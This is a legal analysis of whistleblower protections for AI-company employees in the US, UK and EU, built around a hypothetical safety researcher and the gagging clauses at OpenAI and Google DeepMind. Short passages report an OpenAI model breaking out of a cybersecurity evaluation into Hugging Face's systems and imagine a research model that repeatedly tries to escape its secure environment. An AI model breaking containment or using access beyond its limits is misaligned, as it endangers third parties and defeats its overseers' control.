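The recipients are limited to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, and people inside the company with suitable authority. Other state agencies are not on the list, so Ruth should check which agency she is writing to. The two-step causation test is the same as in section 1102.5.

SB 53's remedies are more limited. A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and may grant interim relief on reasonable cause, but the Act doesn't expressly authorise damages for lost pay or any other economic harm. The location of its whistleblower provisions in the Labor Code makes this worse. Section 1105 preserves an employee's right to damages for violations of "this chapter", which contains section 1102.5, but the legislature put SB 53's provisions in a new chapter.

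A court might still infer a right to damages. Ruth could also claim under section 1102.5 at the same time, or argue that her dismissal violated public policy. California courts have allowed damages for public policy claims since 1980. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law has fewer options, because she can't use section 1102.5. SB 53 was written mainly for employees like her, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to any lost salary.

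### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report legal violations or anything they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An employee who reports such a danger doesn't have to identify a law that was broken or show that a minimum number of people could be harmed. The section covers current and former employees and individual contractors, whether or not making the report was part of their job.

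She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. The law excuses her in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects her supervisor to destroy evidence.

The remedies include reinstatement, or future pay in its place, and compensation for lost "wages, benefits and other remuneration". An employee who has forfeited shares has a better argument for compensation under "other remuneration" than under "wages" alone. Courts can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. However, a court may order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

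New York also has a law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower chapter comparable to SB 53's, so employees will continue to rely on section 740. The RAISE Act should still help them a little, because they will be able to report breaches of its safety rules as violations of law.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegality, and New York is the exception. Illinois is also an exception, because its statute, according to LawAI, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. But most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the states with the most suitably worded laws protect relatively few of the people who train and test the models.

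### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2025 with four colleagues from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu followed with a House version, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025). The bill would give Ruth much the same protection in every state.

#### Who could report, and what

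The bill in the U.S. Congress would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply regardless of a company's computing power or revenue, and it defines "employer" to include almost anyone in commerce who pays people to work. A nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system would have the same rights as a researcher at a frontier developer.

The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and of violations of federal law in developing or using AI. It would also protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

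Sayidali and colleagues apply current law to an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection. The bill would probably have covered her if she could also point to an inadequate response.

That condition is the most disputed part of the text. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law contains it, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the failure to respond appropriately. An employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Ruth's company has made this kind of response by adding safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around.

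The objection is right about the uncertainty but probably overstates what Ruth would have to prove. The bill protects an employee who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, and the definition of an AI violation includes the failure to respond. Ruth would therefore have to show that she had good reason to think the safeguards were inadequate, not that they actually were. Her colleagues' low opinion of the safeguards would be strong evidence that her belief was reasonable.

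Someone who reports early could find it harder to qualify for protection. If Ruth told her manager about the results on the day she got them, the company would not yet have had time to respond badly, and a strict court could hold that the bill did not cover this first report. That would be a strange result, because it is the report everyone should most want her to make.

The recipients are federal regulators and law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company who can act on the problem. They do not include journalists or the public.

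#### Trade secrets again

The bill forbids retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reports of a suspected breach of law, so a company might argue that an employee who gave the government trade secrets about a legal but dangerous model had acted unlawfully and was unprotected. Ruth could reply that Congress can't have meant to protect reports of danger while leaving the evidence for them unprotected, and she might well win. The South African draft avoids the argument by exempting whistleblowers from liability outright, and Congress could do the same by adding one sentence.

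#### Proof and procedure

The bill adopts the contributing-factor test by reference. Its burdens of proof come from a law for airline employees, section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which uses the two-step test already described.

The procedure is also the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Ruth would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

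Ruth might have much less time to start a claim than most summaries suggest. Legal 500 reports a six-year limit, and Gitau and colleagues describe the same limit with some qualifications. But that limit applies to actions in court, which she can bring only after complaining to the Secretary. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, but it adopts the airline law's procedures, under which an employee has 90 days. On a plain reading, Ruth could lose her claim by waiting four months. A short amendment could remove the doubt.

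Borrowing from the airline law also has an advantage, because it may give the employee relief before she wins her case. Gitau and colleagues treat the bill as offering relief only after she has won. Under the airline law's procedure, if the Secretary's investigation finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the Secretary issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement, and the employer's objections do not suspend it. Judges have disagreed, however, about whether federal courts can enforce such preliminary orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

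#### What the employer would pay

A successful employee would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The Secretary or the court could also order any other appropriate remedy. A therapist's bills or the cost of moving to a cheaper city would fit naturally under compensatory damages if Ruth could show that the dismissal caused them, although the bill doesn't list specific losses as South Korea's does.

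Doubling back pay matters a good deal for someone paid partly in shares. On the pay figures for Anthropic's engineers, twice the cash is 86 to 112% of a year's full pay. The doubled award could roughly make up for the lost equity even if a court refused to count the equity, provided that the shares had not risen much in value and Ruth had earned little elsewhere, since pay from another job would reduce the amount to be doubled.

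#### Contracts

No employment contract or company policy could remove these rights, and a company couldn't force Ruth into arbitration, which usually takes place out of public view, before she sought relief. The bill would not stop a company from asking staff to sign a broad non-disclosure agreement, and an employee who doesn't know that the company can't enforce the agreement against her may stay silent.

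### The amendments proposed in July 2026

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, support the bill. They published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues to strengthen the bill. The table gives the main proposals.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of danger | Requires a "failure to appropriately respond" | Drop the phrase |
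| Legal violations | Federal law only | Add state laws about AI |
| Other protected acts | Reporting and assisting investigations | Add helping a colleague to report and refusing an unlawful order |
| Outside evaluators | No clear protection against the developer they test | Cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement |
| Penalties | None beyond what the employee receives | Up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation for organisations; fines and prison for individuals |
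| Equity | Not mentioned | Include it expressly in double back pay |
| Timing | No presumption | Presume retaliation within 90 days of the report |
| Visas | Not mentioned | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation; allow temporary permission to stay and work |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Cannot remove the employee's rights | Forbid agreements that discourage reporting |
| Interim relief | No express provision | Allow it on reasonable cause |
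| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protect it if other channels fail or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

The proposal on outside evaluators addresses a gap in the bill. Developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes under an unpaid partnership. A researcher at such an organisation may discover that the developer published only the flattering results. The bill protects her against retaliation by her own employer, the evaluator, but doesn't clearly protect her if the developer presses the evaluator to take her off the project. The amendment would extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence her work under a written contract, and would let her go straight to court where the Labor Department process doesn't suit her case.

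The visa proposal would let a foreign researcher stay and work before she had won her complaint. Once she credibly showed that she was losing her immigration status because of a report, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to give her up to two years, renewable while the complaint was undecided. This timing matters because back pay would be a poor substitute if it arrived after she had left the country.

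The proposed fines would affect the company's decisions more than Ruth's, because the money would go to the government. One per cent of revenue is $50 million for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, while a private award might be a million or two. The criminal penalties may be harder to get through Congress. An ordinary offence would carry up to a year in prison, but the maximum would rise to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill is mainly meant to protect reports of danger, the higher maximum would apply to many of the managers it targets.

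#### Objections from employers

Industry opposition has been milder than one might expect. LawAI noted that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed, approved of SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The companies' serious argument is the risk to trade secrets that Bullock and Arnold describe. LawAI adds that publicly disclosing a dangerous ability might show criminals or foreign governments how to reproduce it.

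Neither argument has much force against the bill as introduced, because it protects only reports made to the authorities or inside the company. Both are much stronger against the proposed protection for employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from that protection, but details of how a model helps with a cyberattack may be dangerous even if they are not classified.

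### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups sent its chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

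In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked a number of bills this way in their last week before the election campaign, including one on children's safety online. Grassley's attempt did not make the whistleblower bill law, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

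The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats hold majorities in both chambers. Three of the six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority need not hurt its chances. President Donald Trump may be the larger obstacle. In September he described existing powers over technology companies as adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. But he was responding to calls for much heavier regulation, and he might object less to a ban on retaliation.

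### Rival federal proposals and the state laws

Obernolte also wrote the Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. This 269-page discussion draft, released in June 2026, includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider these a step forward but rank Grassley's bill as the strongest proposal.

The draft would also suspend state rules on how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The suspension would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Obernolte and Trahan have since divided the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Obernolte hoped for a committee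 hearing in November and thought the bills could go to a floor vote together in December.

The draft would leave general state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in place. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably also remain in force, because they are general laws that regulate how companies treat employees rather than how they build models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at greater risk of preemption because it applies only to frontier developers.

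Even the general statutes could lose some of their practical value. If Congress suspended SB 53's safety rules, an employee could no longer rely on section 1102.5 when reporting a breach of them. Equally broad federal duties would close this gap, since section 1102.5 also covers federal law. Ruth would be worst off if Congress displaced the state rules without enacting comparable duties or whistleblower protections.

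Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a similar proposal, which would require AI developers to take reasonable precautions and would bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Klobuchar is one of the whistleblower bill's sponsors, so she has a reason to insist on including it.

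Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 takes a different approach. It would make it illegal for a frontier developer to lie about its compliance with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply. This needs little new law, and SB 53 works partly in the same way. Anthropic's proposal would protect Ruth if her company lied about her results, but not a colleague whose company honestly announced that it was releasing a dangerous model.

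In December 2025, Trump ordered several federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The order doesn't repeal any of these laws, so employees in California can still rely on SB 53 unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

### Rewards for information

The SEC's rewards could in theory bring Ruth far more money than any of these statutes, but only for information about breaches of securities law. She would need evidence that her company had misled investors, for example by showing them the same false test results. The SEC's AI cases so far give her limited encouragement. Legal 500 cites settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating what their AI did, whereas Ruth's complaint is that her company's model can do more than the company admits.

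The Justice Department's whistleblower pilot programme, which began in 2024, pays for information that leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million. The information must concern a listed kind of corporate crime, such as foreign bribery or health care fraud, and the list does not include releasing an AI model with weak safeguards.

The False Claims Act is a little more promising. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Ruth might have a valuable claim if her company had sold the model to a federal agency by lying about its safety tests. She would have no claim under the Act if the company had sold the model only to other customers, although the danger to the public would be just as great.

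## What British and European Union law offers employees of AI companies

If Ruth had done the same job in London, where several frontier developers have research teams, British law would have let her report more kinds of danger than most American statutes do. She could have asked a tribunal to order that her salary continue until it decided her case, but she would normally have had to pay her own lawyer even if she won. In Dublin or Paris, she would have relied on a national law implementing a European Union directive, which since August 2026 has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

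### Britain's Employment Rights Act

Parliament added whistleblower protection to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* in 1998. A worker makes a protected disclosure if she gives a permitted recipient information that she reasonably believes tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to anyone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
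- sexual harassment (since 6 April 2026)
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The wrongdoing can happen in any country and fall under any country's law, so a researcher in London can report a decision that managers made in San Francisco.

She must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. The government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, which added sexual harassment to the list, explains that the wrongdoing must generally affect people other than the worker. A warning about a dangerous model should easily meet this requirement.

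The Act covers harm that is "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read in *Kraus v Penna* as probable, not merely possible. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten might therefore lose her protection if she argues that disaster is likely. She would do better to argue that the company is already endangering people, because a one-in-ten chance of disaster is itself a danger. *Kraus* leaves some room for this argument because it concerned a future breach of a legal obligation, not a danger to safety.

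#### Who can report, and to whom

The Act protects "workers", who include employees, agency staff, trainees and many contractors. An agency worker can claim against the company where she is placed if that company largely sets her terms. An employee of an independent evaluator can report a developer's wrongdoing to the developer itself, but she may have no claim against the developer if it then has her taken off the project, a gap that also exists in the American bill.

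These provisions do not protect job applicants outside the health service. Another AI company could refuse to hire Ruth because of her report, and she could not sue it under the Act.

An employee in Britain can always report to her employer or consult a lawyer. She can also report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other recipient whom ministers have listed for a particular subject, if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true and falls within that subject. A model that can attack power stations doesn't clearly fall within the remit of the health and safety or data protection regulators, so she would need advice on where to send her report. Members of Parliament are also on the list.

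Unlike the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, British law sometimes protects a worker who goes to the press. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that going public was reasonable. Ordinarily, she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation if she did. Fear that the employer will destroy the evidence can also meet this last requirement if no regulator covers the subject.

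These extra conditions do not apply if the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious". A risk of mass casualties would seem to qualify, but the tribunal decides whether the wrongdoing was that serious, and Ruth's reasonable belief that it was would not be enough.

#### Contracts that forbid disclosure

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement agreement, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A lifetime ban on criticism, like the one in some Google DeepMind contracts, therefore can't prevent a researcher from reporting a danger to a regulator. It may still prevent her from saying in an interview that the company's leaders are reckless, if she gives no information that would qualify for protection.

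Section 43J doesn't penalise companies for using gagging clauses, and an employer may still threaten to sue a worker who breaks one. Sopher + Co's *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy* describes an appeal ruling that a lawsuit for breach of confidence can itself be unlawful retaliation. The court reasoned that employers could otherwise escape liability by suing the whistleblower.

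The 2025 Act will void terms that stop workers from disclosing harassment or discrimination. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, this change will take effect sometime in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. It doesn't cover disclosures about AI safety, so researchers will still depend on section 43J.

#### Proving the reason for a dismissal

An employee can claim unfair dismissal, whatever her length of service, if her protected disclosure was the only or main reason she was dismissed. This test is much harder to meet than the American one, which requires only that the report contributed to the dismissal. If a tribunal decided that Ruth's company dismissed her mainly for taking confidential test results, she would lose this claim even if her report had also contributed.

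The Court of Appeal's ruling in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022) should worry safety researchers. Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, raised concerns about a legal agreement and questioned the professional awareness of the bank's head of legal in the process. The court upheld a finding that the bank dismissed her for her conduct towards her colleague, not for the disclosure. A researcher who reports an inadequate safeguard often has to say that a colleague did poor work, so the researcher's employer could use the same defence.

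Kong did win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, in which the employee doesn't have to show that whistleblowing was the reason for the dismissal. Compensation for lost earnings in these claims is currently limited to £123,543 or a year's gross pay, whichever is lower, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Employment Rights Act 2025*. There is no such limit for whistleblowing dismissals.

The 2025 Act abolishes the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal in January 2027 and reduces the service an employee ordinarily needs to bring a claim from two years to six months. A researcher who can't prove that her report was the main reason for her dismissal could then recover her full financial loss if the company had no fair reason to dismiss her or used an unfair procedure. This may help AI researchers more than the Act's provisions specifically for whistleblowers.

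Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* gives workers a separate claim for harm other than dismissal, such as a demotion or a threat. The disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer's treatment of the worker. Colleagues who retaliate are personally liable, and the employer is also liable for what they do unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal let an employee bring a section 47B claim against two directors who were involved in his dismissal. An employee dismissed for whistleblowing could therefore bring a claim against the managers who made the decision, with an easier test of causation than in an unfair dismissal claim.

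#### What the employer would pay

A tribunal awards what it considers just and equitable in view of the employee's loss. Under the Act, that loss includes expenses she reasonably incurs because of the dismissal, which could cover Ruth's moving costs and therapist's bills. It also includes any benefit she might reasonably have expected to receive. That wording suits unvested equity better than the wording of American statutes that refer to wages or back pay, though the tribunal would still have to estimate what the shares would be worth and how long Ruth would have stayed.

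Tribunals can also award money for injury to feelings, but only for retaliation other than dismissal. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, these awards exceed £62,900 only in the most exceptional cases, and that sum is small compared with pay at a frontier AI developer.

The tribunal can reduce Ruth's award if she doesn't look for other work. It can also deduct up to a quarter if she reported in bad faith, and more if it thinks she contributed to her own dismissal. In 2012 a tribunal found the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur 75% responsible for his dismissal and cut his compensation by that share, according to Whistleblower Network News' *'We Now Lag Behind'* (2022). Ruth's company would no doubt argue that she caused her own dismissal by taking the test results.

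#### Pay before the ruling

Interim relief under British law could meet Ruth's immediate need for an income. An employee who says she lost her job for whistleblowing can ask the tribunal for it within seven days of the dismissal. She has to show that her claim is likely to succeed, which courts have described as having a "pretty good chance". This standard is harder to meet than California's, which requires reasonable cause.

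If she succeeds and the company refuses to take her back, the tribunal orders it to continue her contract until the case ends. She receives her pay and benefits during that time and doesn't have to return the money if she later loses the case. Her equity might also continue to vest, though the company could object that her shares came from its American parent under a separate agreement.

The seven-day deadline is the main weakness. Ruth would have a week after losing her job to find a lawyer and assemble convincing evidence, without access to her work files. The 2025 Act provides for extending the deadline for most tribunal claims from three months to six, but it doesn't change this one. Workers who aren't employees can't get this relief.

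#### Legal costs

In employment tribunals, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Ruth would therefore pay her legal fees out of her compensation, whereas a successful claimant under Sarbanes-Oxley recovers them from the employer. Public legal aid generally doesn't cover whistleblowing claims. Supporters of the proposed Office of the Whistleblower want to spare employees this expense.

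The rule also protects an employee who loses, because she doesn't usually have to pay the company's lawyers. A tribunal can make an exception if she behaved unreasonably or her claim had no reasonable prospect of success. Higher courts follow different rules, so an appeal carries more risk. Whistleblower Network News reports that a judge ordered Jennie Fecitt, a Manchester nurse, and two colleagues to pay £21,000 towards the health service's legal fees after they lost their case.

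### The EU's whistleblower directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that every member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. A researcher in Dublin would therefore sue under Irish law, and the outcome would depend partly on how well Ireland has implemented the directive.

The directive covers more people than the British Act, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former staff, and applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and any company that the whistleblower owns or works for. An evaluation company could therefore claim its loss if a developer cancelled its contract because one of its staff had reported the developer. South Korea's scheme excludes this kind of loss. The directive also treats industry-wide blacklisting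 as retaliation, though whistleblowers would need evidence of an agreement to blacklist them.

#### Proof and confidential information

A whistleblower has to show that she made a report and suffered harm, but she doesn't have to offer separate evidence that the two are linked. The court then presumes retaliation, and whoever harmed her must prove that they acted on "duly justified grounds". The presumption has no time limit like California's 90 days or South Korea's two years.

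Ruth's company would say it dismissed her for mishandling confidential information. That defence would be weak, because someone who reports in line with the directive doesn't breach any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. Disclosing trade secrets is lawful on the same condition. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Copying test results she was already entitled to read would probably be safe, but breaking into a colleague's account would not.

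No contract can waive these rights, and a company can't require staff to agree in advance to arbitration instead.

#### Compensation and interim relief

Member states must ensure "full compensation" for the damage whistleblowers suffer and provide remedies "as appropriate", including interim relief. But both duties apply "in accordance with national law", which leaves governments considerable discretion. Ireland, for example, limits compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal to five years' pay. That would be ample for most people, but perhaps not for a researcher whose shares were about to multiply in value. Irish employees have 21 days to ask a court for interim relief, compared with seven in Britain.

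#### Support that states must or may provide

Article 20 of the directive requires every member state to give whistleblowers access to free, independent advice and to effective help from the authorities in dealing with retaliation. Member states must also provide legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, on the terms set by other EU directives. For an ordinary claim against an employer in the same country, the right to legal aid depends on national law.

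The directive also allows member states to give whistleblowers financial help and psychological support "in the framework of legal proceedings", but does not require them to.

France has chosen to go further. Under its main whistleblower law, which Parliament strengthened in 2022, the authorities that receive external reports may arrange psychological support. They may also grant temporary financial relief to a whistleblower if they consider that her finances have seriously deteriorated because of her report. As in South Korea, nobody has a right to this relief. The law doesn't set an amount or create a fund to pay for it.

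French courts can also make the employer pay early. A whistleblower who challenges retaliation can ask for an advance towards her legal costs or, if the report has badly damaged her finances, towards her living expenses. The judge must rule quickly and can decide at any stage that she may keep the money. This would suit Ruth better than most American remedies, because the money could arrive while she still had bills to pay and would come from the company that dismissed her.

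### Reports under the EU's AI Act

The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and the protection of personal data. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, extends the directive to breaches of the Act. This protection started on 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, keeps 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date but postpones the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028 (Council of the European Union, 2026). This narrows what employees can report in the meantime, since a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. However, the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which might help someone whose company clearly won't be ready to comply.

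Most frontier researchers will care more about the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks. If Ruth worked in Dublin, she could report that her company had released such a model with inadequate safeguards. She would not have to show a catastrophic risk, which California's SB 53 requires for reports of danger.

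Protection may still be uneven in practice. The information site artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement the extension to the AI Act. Although the AI Act binds companies directly, the protection for whistleblowers comes from a directive, which governments must put into national law. If a national statute lists the EU laws it covers but not the AI Act, an employer could argue that the statute doesn't protect an employee who reports a breach of the Act.

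#### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a model provider can send reports and documents in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. A secure inbox lets the Office ask them questions without learning who they are.

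The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A report through this channel counts as an external report under the directive, so a researcher doesn't have to tell her employer first.

The channel can help a researcher avoid retaliation by hiding her identity, though this works poorly if only four people saw the test results. The Office doesn't decide claims for unfair dismissal or pay compensation. If Ruth's employer identified and dismissed her, she would have to go to a national court.

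Ruth could use the channel from San Francisco, but EU law would probably do little for her there. The EU can't easily stop an American company from dismissing an employee in California, and SB 53 doesn't cover reports to European authorities. She would be safer sending the same information to California's Attorney General.

### A serious danger that breaches no duty

A colleague in Dublin might study a model that the company uses only for its own research. In tests, the model repeatedly tries to break out of its secure environment, and she fears it could disable hospital computers if it succeeded. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't cover models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market, so the company may not have breached any of its duties under the Act.

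She would have a weak case under the directive alone. A "breach" must be unlawful or defeat the purpose of the EU rules. She could argue that the AI Act exists to protect people's safety and that her company is defeating this purpose, but the EU deliberately excluded research models. Her argument would be stronger if the company was keeping the model off the market mainly to avoid the rules.

Her best argument under the directive is that she reasonably but mistakenly thought the rules applied. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and within the directive's scope. A court might well accept this argument, because few engineers could say exactly where the exemption for research ends. She would weaken it by writing in her report that the company had done nothing illegal.

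Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has argued that existing EU protection for reports about product safety may also cover some concerns about AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. That would help an employee who reports a defective product on sale, but is less likely to help one who reports a model never released outside the company.

Irish law would protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because the Irish statute, like the British one, separately covers danger to anyone's health or safety. French law would also protect her, because it covers threats to the public interest. German law might not protect her, because Germany's whistleblower statute, like the EU directive, covers only reports of violations.

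She could still rely on freedom of expression there. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this freedom can protect an employee who reveals lawful conduct if the information is important enough to the public. But the court weighs that interest against the harm to the employer, so the outcome is hard to predict. She would also have to take her case through the German courts before bringing it to the European Court, probably without a salary for much of that time.

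## What AI companies' contracts and pay put at risk

Before she ran her first test, Ruth signed several contracts that govern what she may say about the company, where she can sue it and what happens to her shares when she leaves. Frontier developers don't publish these contracts. Outsiders know about them mainly because employees of OpenAI in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026 publicly objected to their wording.

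### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to reveal confidential information (non-disclosure) or criticise the company (non-disparagement). The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

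Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for such promises. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay employees had already earned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements to any third party, if the speaker made them in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A true statement can be disparaging, and LawAI notes that the ban would have applied even to criticism based on publicly known facts. Employees had little time to get advice. According to Gizmodo, some had a week to sign the agreement or give up their equity.

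Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 without signing. The Decoder reports that he disclosed the terms to Vox. He wrote at the time that he didn't know how to value the equity he was giving up, but it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Few others could say publicly that they were free to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted seven people who had said so. Its title refers to the canaries that miners used to detect gas. Silence is a warning sign because someone bound by the non-disparagement clause can't admit that it exists, while someone free of it can say so. But silence is weak evidence about any one person, who may have preferred not to comment.

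Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it. In his apology, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity provisions. Gizmodo reports that Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed some of them. Altman may have signed without reading the relevant passage, but that made little difference to employees, who had to decide whether to sign their exit agreements without knowing that the company would never carry out the threat.

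Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not cancel it, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release most former employees from clauses they had already signed. Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his equity. Former employees still owed OpenAI ordinary duties of confidentiality.

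#### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. The signatories asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop withholding vested pay as punishment for it. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

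Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin in the press coverage that accompanied the whistleblowers' letter. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have kept them from saying more. That is plausible, but people with nothing more to reveal would have written much the same letter. Agreements like these make it hard for readers to judge how serious a warning is.

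#### The complaint to the SEC

Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also argued in a letter to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. They said the agreements made no exception for such reports.

The rule is unusual because the SEC can penalise a company for the wording of a contract without showing that the contract stopped anyone from reporting. It also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined in 2023 for asking departing employees to give up any whistleblower reward. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not have helped an employee who wanted to warn another agency about a dangerous model. The fines go to the government, so a successful complaint would not have replaced anyone's lost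 pay.

### The Google DeepMind clause

In 2024 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed a confidentiality agreement containing a clause that he later said "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK, Kirsch objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work and posted the clause online on 21 October.

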